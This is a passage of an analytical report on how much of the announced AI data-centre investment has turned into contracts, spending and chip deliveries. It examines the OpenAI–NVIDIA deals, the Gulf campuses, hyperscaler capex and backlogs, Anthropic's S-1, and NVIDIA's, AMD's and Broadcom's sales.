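In September 2025, NVIDIA and OpenAI signed a letter of intent covering at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. OpenAI was to install the first gigawatt, with Vera Rubin chips, in the second half of 2026, and NVIDIA would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. Jensen Huang later put NVIDIA's sales from Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, NVIDIA would have invested up to one dollar in OpenAI for every four it received in sales.

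The letter never became a contract. In November 2025 NVIDIA warned in its quarterly filing that there was no assurance it would sign a definitive agreement. In February 2026 Huang told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that NVIDIA would invest one step at a time. Later that month the companies settled on the $30 billion share purchase instead.

NVIDIA's investment fell by 70%, but OpenAI's planned purchases fell by only half, from 10 gigawatts in the letter to the five it announced alongside the share purchase. At Bernstein's estimate of 3.9 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, that is a drop from about 2.6 million chips to 1.3 million. The actual drop may be smaller, because OpenAI had not ordered the full 10 gigawatts.

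The Ohio campus then restored much of what the letter had offered. NVIDIA's guarantee of up to $105 billion covers 4.25 gigawatts there, reserved almost entirely for NVIDIA equipment. If this capacity is separate from the five gigawatts in the share deal, OpenAI plans 9.25 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems in total, close to the original figure. NVIDIA's maximum exposure is $135 billion, more than the letter's $100 billion, though most of it is a guarantee NVIDIA may never have to pay.

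The letter's first milestone, one gigawatt for OpenAI, looks out of reach. NVIDIA sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin products to all its customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is about half a gigawatt. Even if all the systems had gone to OpenAI, it would have been about half a gigawatt short and would still have needed time to install them.

### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and $600 billion

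Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Three months later, OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion, 57% lower, which CNBC reported as a reset of expectations.

The $1.4 trillion covers the eight years from the end of 2025 to 2033, while the other figure covers the five years to 2030. How much of the $1.4 trillion would have fallen in those five years depends on how fast OpenAI expected its spending to grow.

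| Annual growth in spending | Part of the $1.4 trillion due by 2030 | $600 billion compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| None | $875 billion | 31% lower |
| 10% | $747 billion | 20% lower |
| 25% | $579 billion | 4% higher |
| 40% | $446 billion | 35% higher |

OpenAI expects its annual revenue to grow nearly twelvefold by 2030. Its spending already far exceeds its revenue, so spending will probably grow more slowly, but 25% a year is a modest assumption for that growth. OpenAI may therefore have cut its plans little or not at all.

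The figures probably cover different items too. Altman had described the $1.4 trillion as the cost of about 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the full cost of building and equipping a data centre, most of which cloud companies and developers would pay upfront. The $600 billion is OpenAI's own spending on computing, much of it rent. Altman did not itemise his total, so it is hard to tell how he treated overlapping deals. OpenAI had announced 10 gigawatts with NVIDIA, six with AMD and 10 with Broadcom, and all those chips need space at sites such as Stargate's. Adding the chip deals to the sites would count some gigawatts twice.

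If OpenAI spent the $600 billion on rent, it could rent an average of 9 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030. This assumes the rate in its Oracle contract, which is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year if OpenAI uses the full 4.5 gigawatts for five years. If the capacity grew steadily from almost nothing, it would reach about 18 gigawatts by the end of 2030. OpenAI would keep paying rent for that capacity after 2030, but the cloud companies would already have bought the chips, so the smaller total is compatible with large chip orders before 2030.

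OpenAI has taken on more sites since February. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that the company was planning a $30 billion, 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia. That is $9.4 billion per gigawatt, less than the $12.7 billion that Bernstein allows for land, buildings, power and cooling alone, so the figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. The Ohio lease followed in August. OpenAI may have included both sites in its February total, though most of the Ohio spending will come after 2030.

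### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, would build 5 gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles and operate them with American companies. The governments reserved the computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Construction was starting on a 1-gigawatt first phase, known as Stargate UAE, while the full 5 gigawatts were a public pledge.

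The US required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the UAE, partly because officials feared that Chinese companies might get access to them. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, or the equivalent. The first 200 megawatts need about 100,000 chips, based on the number per megawatt at Abilene, so this approval covered roughly a third.

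A larger arrangement reportedly let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. One year's allowance would fill the first 200 megawatts. The other 800 megawatts would need about 200,000 Rubin GPUs, or two more years of the allowance, and the full 5 gigawatts would take about 13 years. The pace of construction would then depend more on the allowance than on funding.

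The United States relaxed its export rules in July 2026. G42, its cloud company Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips and servers (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE was also the first Arab country to join A:5, the group of trusted partners in American export rules (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Chips for the capacity that OpenAI was discussing with the UAE in the autumn would therefore need a licence only if the importer was not one of the exempt companies.

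MGX did not receive the same exemption and still has to apply, though the Commerce Department said it would "favorably review" applications involving the fund. The rule is also politically contested. MGX used a digital currency linked to the Trump family for its $2 billion investment in Binance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the export decision, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A later administration could restore the licence requirement before most of the campus is built.

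The Iran war has affected the campus more visibly than the export rules have. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target and published a map of its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. By September the UAE was revising its plans, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. It was unclear how this would affect costs and timing. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

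In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre company, said it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was about to test their equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Reuters had reported that the first 200 megawatts would come online in 2026, so a delay of weeks or months looks likely. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna was also due to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

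Epoch AI expects the full first gigawatt to be complete in January 2028 and to cost $37.9 billion, while Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. Epoch AI's newest satellite image, taken in November 2025, before the war, shows only the first two buildings. It assumes that builders started eight more soon afterwards, but in December 2026 Khazna was still mobilising for the next phase. If construction of those eight starts in early 2027 and takes about 18 months, as it did for the first two, the first gigawatt would be complete in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. At most 4% of the promised capacity has buildings ready for chips.

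### Humain

PIF launched Humain during the same Gulf tour by President Trump. TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse* describes the partnership with AMD as spanning Saudi Arabia and the United States, so some of the money may pay for American sites. NVIDIA and Humain announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, with several hundred thousand chips and a first order of 18,000. In November 2025 Humain raised its goal to as many as 600,000 NVIDIA chips within three years.

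That month the Commerce Department gave Humain the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. The full 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts at Abilene's density and make up 6% of the 600,000 chips. The UAE's July 2026 exemption did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain's larger plans still depended on further approvals.

Two loans announced in November 2026 are the firmest public evidence of Humain's purchases. The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state lender, and Humain announced the agreements, worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), on 9 November in a statement carried by TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). One loan, of up to $293 million, pays for GPUs with about 25 megawatts of IT power. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt of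 future IT capacity. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the agreements convert into loans just over half of a non-binding framework of up to 4.5 billion riyals that Infra and Humain signed in January.

Twenty-five megawatts would hold about 12,000 Blackwell chips, or half as many Rubin GPUs. Even 12,000 is fewer than the 18,000 in Humain's first NVIDIA order and about 2% of the 600,000. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, 25 megawatts of racks would cost about $630 million. Infra's loan would cover a little under half of that, compared with the 65% that Valor's lenders covered for xAI. Humain has to find the rest elsewhere, unless it is buying cheaper equipment.

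The grid loan is stronger evidence of Humain's intentions than of its chip orders. The 1-gigawatt connection matches the scale of its earlier announcements and must exist before the chips can run, but it costs about 1% as much as a full gigawatt of data centres. If customers do not appear, Saudi Arabia can use the substations for something else, while unused chips lose value quickly. Humain therefore keeps the option to build at that scale without paying for it yet.

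Other projects are at earlier stages. In October 2026 Humain asked for bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion, which would cover the building, power and cooling but not the chips, which would cost about $2.5 billion more. Later that month Humain expanded its deal with NVIDIA by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

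The 50 megawatts for the American customer may be better evidence of chip demand than a larger sum with no customer. Humain's difficulty is finding enough such tenants, and enough investors from outside the state. Infra is a state lender and the state oil company Aramco owns 49% of Humain, so Infra's loans do not show whether a commercial bank would lend on the same terms. In September Humain was preparing to raise billions of dollars by selling shares on the stock market, and Hancock (2026) warned in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that it might struggle to secure customers. Humain also planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for 250 megawatts of data centres, Al Eqtisadiah reported, citing unnamed sources. That is $10 million per megawatt, as in the Riyadh tender, so the money would pay for the buildings and others would have to buy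 the chips.

### What five cases can prove

These five announcements are too few and too unusual to give a realisation rate. They are among the largest and best known, and presidents attended the launch of two of them. Governments and companies have stronger reasons to rescue projects like these than to rescue an ordinary data centre, while smaller pledges can disappear without anyone recording it. But projects this large are harder to finance and supply with power, so they may run later than average.

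The five cases are also linked. OpenAI is a partner, tenant or intended customer in four of them, and all five involve NVIDIA chips. If OpenAI's revenue fell well short of its forecasts, Stargate, the Ohio campus and Abu Dhabi's first phase could all shrink at once.

None of the final deadlines has passed, so a low percentage of working capacity does not prove failure, and only interim dates offer a fair test so far. Abilene has roughly kept to its 2026 schedule, Abu Dhabi's first buildings are slightly late, and Lordstown and NVIDIA's first gigawatt for OpenAI have fallen well behind. Abilene's chips show that some of the announced money is real, and the end of the $100 billion letter shows that a precise sum with named partners can lapse within five months. Estimating how often either happens would require a complete list of pledges whose deadlines have passed, including those that nobody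 followed up.

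## What the buyers' accounts and contracts show

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the largest buyers of AI hardware, are publicly traded in the United States, so they have to publish accounts every quarter. These accounts give a fuller record than a few famous deals because they include contracts that nobody announced. But the companies rarely separate AI from their other business, and they usually report contracts as totals without naming the other party.

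### Where a commitment appears

A company discloses most of its purchase and lease commitments in the notes to its accounts rather than recording them as debts, because it owes nothing until the supplier or landlord delivers.

| Item | What it records | How binding it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | Money spent on long-lived assets | Final | Most rented buildings and computing |
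| Capex plan | Managers' forecast, usually for one year | Not binding | Later years |
| Purchase commitments | Contracts to buy chips, servers, energy and other goods | Binding, sometimes with a fee for cancelling | Orders the company can cancel for free |
| Leases not yet begun | Future rent on buildings or equipment that the landlord has yet to hand over | Binding if the landlord delivers | Hardware the tenant will install |
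| Guarantees and backstops | Promises to pay if another company does not | Binding, but may never cost anything | How likely a payment is |
| Remaining performance obligations | Contracted sales that the company has yet to deliver | Binding on the customer | Pay-as-you-go sales, and whether the customer can pay |

The last item, which Alphabet calls revenue backlog, is the only one that records money coming in. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines it as commitments in customer contracts, mainly for Google Cloud, that the company has not yet counted as revenue. A cloud provider's backlog therefore consists of its customers' purchase commitments. If the provider then orders chips to serve those customers, it has a purchase commitment of its own, which turns into capex as the chips arrive, so one data centre can appear in backlog, purchase commitments and capex.

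### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Capex rose sharply at all five companies. In the table, the 2026 plans for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta come from Fortune's October reporting, and the other figures come from the companies' results.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $131 billion | About $220 billion |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | About $170 billion |
| Alphabet | About $91 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
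| Meta | About $72 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion in the year to May 2025 | About $50 billion in the year to May 2026, as planned in December 2025 |

The first four companies spent a little over $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, an increase of about 80%. Their definitions of capex differ slightly, since Microsoft and Meta include some leased equipment.

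After three quarters, Alphabet still had about a third of its planned 2026 capex left to spend. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capex rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third. To meet its plan, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months, at least 23% more than in the record third quarter. A late delivery could move several billion dollars of that into 2027 even if Alphabet's plans don't change.

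Servers account for most of the spending. In early 2026 Alphabet's finance chief said about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and the rest on data centres and networking. Microsoft said roughly two-thirds of its capex went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Both shares are close to the two-thirds of a new AI site's cost that analysts attribute to racks. Amazon and Meta publish no comparable split. If the 60% share applied in the third quarter, Alphabet bought about $31 billion of servers, many of them containing its own TPUs.

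### Capex in the American economy

Customs and national accounts data offer a check on these figures that is independent of the companies. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated the combined contribution of American investment in computers, other information equipment and software to economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. They then subtracted imports of technology goods, because imported hardware adds to another country's output.

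Before subtracting imports, technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter. After subtracting them, it contributed almost 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. That was about a fifth of GDP growth over the nine months, still a lot for a category that makes up about 4% of the economy. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025 to information equipment and software. The two results are compatible because Furman measured demand, and imports met much of it.

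The import figures are more useful for judging chip demand. US server imports were worth almost twice as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in the same months of 2024, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. The hyperscalers were therefore spending capex on imported machines, at least up to September 2025.

The method can overstate AI's contribution because the technology category includes a great deal of ordinary software and office equipment. The method can also understate the contribution, because statisticians may record some GPU servers as parts used up in production rather than as investment. An output-side calculation, which adds up the value technology industries produce, gave 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. Hyperscaler capex has grown so much since then that the 2025 results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

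### The $3 trillion of future commitments

In late October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in payments that the five companies had contracted to make in future years. Leases account for $1.3 trillion and other purchases for $1.9 trillion, according to 凤凰网's report on the count. Alphabet's commitments were more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's were more than $800 billion.

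Alphabet's commitments are mostly purchases. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not started. Nearly half of Meta's commitments are leases that have not started, some with payments over 30 years. Subtracting both companies from the total leaves about $1.3 trillion for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, of which roughly $800 billion would be leases.

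This difference matters to chipmakers because a purchase commitment for servers is close to a chip order, while a lease usually pays for a building that the tenant still has to fill with servers. Meta's 30-year leases will outlast several generations of chips, and the rent doesn't cover any chips. Some leases do include hardware, since hyperscalers also rent finished computing capacity from neoclouds.

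The $3 trillion also includes spending unrelated to AI. Meta's figure includes consumer devices from its Reality Labs division, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licences for films, sport and other content. The total also includes electricity contracts. Bloomberg left out existing debt and leases that have already begun, so the total does not cover everything the companies owe. Microsoft's purchase and construction figures date from the end of June because it had not updated them since its annual report.

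Part of Alphabet's total may be for chips it will sell. The company now supplies complete TPU systems to customers, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. If it has ordered parts for those systems, the total reflects its customers' demand for chips as well as its own.

The total is growing quickly. 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* gave Bloomberg's July count as nearly $2.4 trillion for four companies, excluding Oracle. Alphabet had $902 billion in that count, so its commitments grew by about $150 billion in three months, roughly three times the $51 billion it spent on capex that quarter. Its new contracts must have been worth more than $150 billion, because some older commitments turned into spending and left the total.

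Adding these commitments to the capex plans would count the same spending twice, because purchase commitments become capex when the goods arrive. The $3 trillion also can't be converted into a definite number of chips, because the companies do not publish what share of the $1.9 trillion of purchases is for servers. A two-thirds share would be almost $1.3 trillion, or between two and three years of server spending at the 2026 rate, while a one-third share would be little more than a year's worth.

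### State funds and private rounds by comparison

State funds invest much less in data centres than these buyers do. State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, but some of it went to labs and software. If 36% went to data centres, as in IE University's sample of deals, data centres received about $24 billion, or 5% of that year's capex at the 14 largest publicly traded operators. If lenders supplied 70% of each project's funding, that money could have supported about $79 billion of projects, or 18% of the same capex. The 18% figure is generous, because state funds also bought existing data centres, and a hyperscaler may buy the chips for a site that a state fund owns.

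Private rounds are larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced rounds in 2026 totaling about $217 billion, excluding money that depends on later conditions and one probable overlap. That equals 27% of the nearly $800 billion that NVIDIA expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend that year. At least $60 billion of the total came from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, so money from other investors equals at most about a fifth of the hyperscalers' expected spending.

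That fifth is an upper limit on the chips the rounds paid for directly in 2026, since labs do not spend all of a round in the year they raise it. The rounds have a larger indirect effect because they help labs sign the long contracts that cloud providers rely on when they buy hardware. Much of the hyperscalers' capex may therefore depend on labs' ability to keep raising money.

### How much of the backlog comes from a few labs

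Microsoft had commercial remaining performance obligations of $677 billion at the end of September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The total covers ordinary business software as well as computing, and equals more than two and a half years of Microsoft's cloud revenue at the current rate.

The increase over the year was about $286 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and in November Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion. Together the two contracts nearly equal the whole increase. The comparison is inexact because Microsoft has since delivered some of that computing and signed other customers, but growth would have been much lower without the two labs.

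In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $281 billion. The other 55% had grown by 28% in a year, a healthy rate for a company of its size but far below the growth of the whole backlog. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, or 11% of Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI spent at that rate all year and signed nothing new, its share of the backlog would have fallen to about 37% by September.

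Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. Its backlog (remaining performance obligations) was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, and its contract with OpenAI is worth more than $300 billion over five years. If the whole contract was in the backlog, OpenAI made up at least 57% of it. The backlog was about 25 times Oracle's capex in the year to May 2025, so Oracle has to build most of the capacity before it can collect the money.

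Amazon also has contracts with both labs, worth an extra $100 billion from OpenAI over eight years and more than $100 billion from Anthropic over ten. Rijo reported that a $16.8 billion sale to Crux AI makes up about 3% of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog. Google is a minority shareholder in Crux AI.

A loss of confidence in OpenAI would therefore affect several hyperscalers at once. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, the extra Amazon contract and its share of Microsoft's backlog total about $680 billion, more than the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI told investors it would spend on computing by 2030. The two figures are compatible if some of the contracts run beyond 2030. The contracts leave little of that budget for other suppliers before then, unless OpenAI raises it or delays some payments.

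### Anthropic's share-sale filing

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. It is the first detailed public account of a leading independent lab's finances. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so its obligations are known only from announcements and its suppliers' accounts.

Reports on Anthropic's S-1 give very different totals for its computing commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a maximum of $567 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) arrives at roughly $800 billion. Part of the gap probably comes from how each writer treated options, conditional contracts and deals signed after the end of the accounting period. All three totals are several times the $130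 billion of spending that Anthropic had announced with Amazon and Microsoft.

The new figures make it less clear that Anthropic's revenue from customers can comfortably cover its computing costs. If Anthropic paid the lowest total, $441 billion, evenly over ten years, it would owe $44 billion a year. At $800 billion, it would owe $80 billion a year. In April its revenue was running at a little over $30 billion a year. Revenue has been growing fast, and the payments probably start low and rise, so the early years may be easier than the average. But Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

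Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, Mowshowitz found, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. An $80 billion loss in its accounts came from the rising value of notes that convert into shares, and used no cash. Investors' money has so far paid for very few chips directly. It has mainly let Anthropic sign contracts that cloud companies can build for. On the lowest estimate, Anthropic's commitments are 3.4 times the cash it holds.

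The risk in this arrangement is a mismatch in contract lengths. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its computing for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If a lab's contracts fix its computing costs at $60 for every $100 of current revenue, a 20% fall in revenue halves the amount left for staff and everything else, from $40 to $20, and a 40% fall leaves nothing. The cloud provider's backlog may give no warning of such a fall.

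Forlini reported that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. If it does, some of its spending will move from rent to direct purchases of equipment, and chipmakers will depend on Anthropic's credit instead of a hyperscaler's.

### Who pays for the hardware

Until recently hyperscalers could pay for nearly all of their capex from profits. The usual test is free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026, for the second quarter in a row. The company generated $42.3 billion in cash and spent $51.4 billion on capex, a shortfall of $9.1 billion, even though its operating income rose by 30%.

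Profit and cash flow differ because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter, about a sixth of its capital spending. The rest will reduce profits later. If it spent $200 billion in a year, 60% of it on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings and equipment that last twenty, those purchases would add $24 billion to its annual depreciation. Carpinelli and colleagues expect this pattern to hold down free cash flow for a long time, because companies must keep replacing chips even after they stop expanding.

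Besides capex, changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory contributed to Alphabet's shortfall, using $17.4 billion of cash. Without those changes, Alphabet would have covered its capex with about $8 billion to spare, so some of the shortfall could close by itself.

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, and bought back no stock. The sales raised $32 billion more than it needed to cover its cash shortfall. If it generates about as much cash in the fourth quarter as in the third, its planned capex will leave another shortfall of $21 billion to $31 billion, which the extra money would cover.

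Microsoft still paid out $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the same quarter, but Meta's free cash flow has turned negative, as Oracle's did earlier. Oracle told investors in late October that it expects its free cash flow to be positive again by 2028. Until then, it plans to reduce its upfront payments by using supplier finance and advance payments from customers. Both methods move the cost of a chip order onto another company. A supplier that waits longer for payment is in effect lending to Oracle, and a lab that pays in advance may be using its own investors' cash.

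Private lenders fund projects that hyperscalers prefer to keep off their balance sheets, or that weaker borrowers could not finance alone. Hyperscalers sometimes support these loans. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, close to NVIDIA's $105 billion cap for the Ohio campus. In both cases, a lender to a small developer relies on the credit of a much larger company.

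### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England has warned that the growing use of debt to pay for AI infrastructure could add to risks in the financial system. It is concerned partly about the links between AI companies and their lenders, because losses at one company could spread to the others.

If OpenAI could not make its contracted payments, Oracle would lose rent, the owners of the sites Oracle leases would have a weaker tenant, NVIDIA might have to honour guarantees, and insurers and pension funds holding the related debt would lose money. An investor with shares in one company and bonds in another might find that both depended on OpenAI.

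The Bank has also judged that AI companies' share prices look stretched. Labs and some hyperscalers are now raising money by selling shares, so a fall in prices would make new capacity harder to finance too.

### Whether contracts justify the spending

The industry replies that it is spending to meet demand that customers have already signed for. Azure's revenue grew by 48% in the year to September 2026. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). At that quarterly rate, Google Cloud's customers have contracted for more than four years of sales. A company with that much unfilled business has good reason to build, and would lose customers to rivals if it waited.

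Alphabet's accounts support this only in part. Its backlog of $567.7 billion is a little over half of the $1,055 billion it has committed to purchases and leases. The two figures need not match, because Alphabet uses much of its computing for Search, YouTube and its own AI models, which customers do not order in advance. But about $490 billion of its commitments depends on Alphabet's own forecasts rather than on signed cloud contracts.

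Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run. The big cloud companies' published prices for a similar rack come to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully rented rack would repay its cost in less than a year, well before it became obsolete.

Large labs pay much less than published prices. Oracle's contract with OpenAI comes to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, and each gigawatt costs around $50 billion to build. Before running costs and interest, Oracle and its partners would need almost four of the contract's five years to recover that cost. If OpenAI left after three years, they would need another tenant for chips that were by then at least one generation old, and whether the investment made money would depend on what that tenant paid.

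## What the chip suppliers' sales and orders show

An announced investment appears in a chip designer's sales figures only after it has led to a delivery. Suppliers also publish how much they have promised to buy from their own suppliers, which shows how much demand they expect. These commitments are weaker evidence than sales, because customers often order more than they need during a shortage.

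### NVIDIA's October quarter

NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. That was about 93% of its total sales (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion. All other customers, including neoclouds, AI labs, state-backed companies and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion, up 195% on the year.

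The table compares those figures with earlier quarters. The July 2026 figure for hyperscalers comes from *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026). The 2025 and April 2026 rows are approximate because they are calculated from published growth rates, including those in Tunguz (2026).

| Quarter to | Hyperscalers | All other customers | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24 billion | $17 billion | 41% |
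| October 2025 | $35 billion | $16 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43 billion | $32 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The other customers' purchases grew 195% partly because they had fallen slightly in the same quarter a year earlier. Chen (2026) found in *Chart* that these customers alone accounted for the acceleration in NVIDIA's annual growth up to July. Since July, the hyperscalers' purchases have grown 23% and the other customers' 18%.

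NVIDIA's sales also give a rough idea of how many gigawatts of hardware it delivers. The quarter's Vera Rubin sales would equip about half a gigawatt. If the rest were Blackwell systems at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, NVIDIA delivered enough for 3.4 to 4 gigawatts in three months. At that pace, it could equip all 10 gigawatts of Stargate in less than nine months. The estimate is probably a little high, because some sales replace or extend equipment at existing sites.

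NVIDIA expects sales of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, plus or minus 3%, Oreskovic reported. The forecast is 12% above the October quarter, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand* (2026) reports that it covers an extra week and excludes data-centre chips for China. Sales per week would rise by only about 4%.

NVIDIA raised its forecast for sales growth in the following financial year from about 70% to about 75%. Before August, analysts had expected 44%, according to Kyal. If the January quarter matches the forecast, NVIDIA's sales for the current year will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would take them to about $740 billion. The five extra percentage points would add about $21 billion.

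### Sales to governments

NVIDIA does not report sales to governments separately in its accounts. It uses the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. This definition describes the purpose of the computing regardless of who pays for it, so private spending by a telephone company or neocloud can count.

In February 2026 NVIDIA said its sovereign AI sales had more than tripled to over $30 billion in the financial year just ended, or about 14% of its total sales. It named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main buyers. None of these countries is in the Gulf, although Gulf funds have made many of the largest pledges. The United States approved the first large shipments to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain only in November 2025, so few of their chips could have arrived before the financial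 year ended.

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, has signed large contracts to rent computing capacity to Microsoft and Meta. If NVIDIA counts Nebius as a Dutch sovereign customer, some of NVIDIA's "sovereign" chips serve American hyperscalers.

NVIDIA has also treated government-backed agreements as signs of demand long before delivering any chips. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, highlighted a Saudi agreement for another 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs, according to National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. A year later, the firmest public evidence of purchases covered only about 12,000 GPUs.

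### AMD, Broadcom and Google's TPUs

The other chip designers are much smaller than NVIDIA, but their orders include demand that does not appear in NVIDIA's accounts. AMD's data-centre division had sales of $16.6 billion in 2025, including ordinary server processors. That was less than a tenth of NVIDIA's data-centre sales over roughly the same period. AMD would become a far larger supplier if OpenAI completed their six-gigawatt agreement.

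Broadcom helps Google and other companies design their own accelerators and arranges their manufacture. Its AI sales were $20 billion in its financial year to early November 2025, up 65%. In December 2025 it reported $73 billion of AI orders for delivery over the next 18 months. That averages about $12 billion a quarter, nearly twice its AI sales of $6.5 billion in the latest quarter.

Anthropic ordered $21 billion of complete TPU racks from Broadcom. Suppliers rarely name the AI lab behind an order, as Broadcom did here. The order shows that a lab can buy chips without going through a hyperscaler. Google's own TPUs normally appear both as sales at Broadcom and as capex at Alphabet, so adding the two would count the same chips twice.

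### What limited output in 2026

An AI accelerator combines a processor, which TSMC makes on a silicon wafer, with high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS, mounts the two side by side on a shared base. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging limits how many accelerators can be made.

Packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI chips at first. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage on the company's lack of capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process. TSMC set out to double that capacity in 2025. By January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, was telling investors that cloud companies saw wafers from TSMC as their bottleneck.

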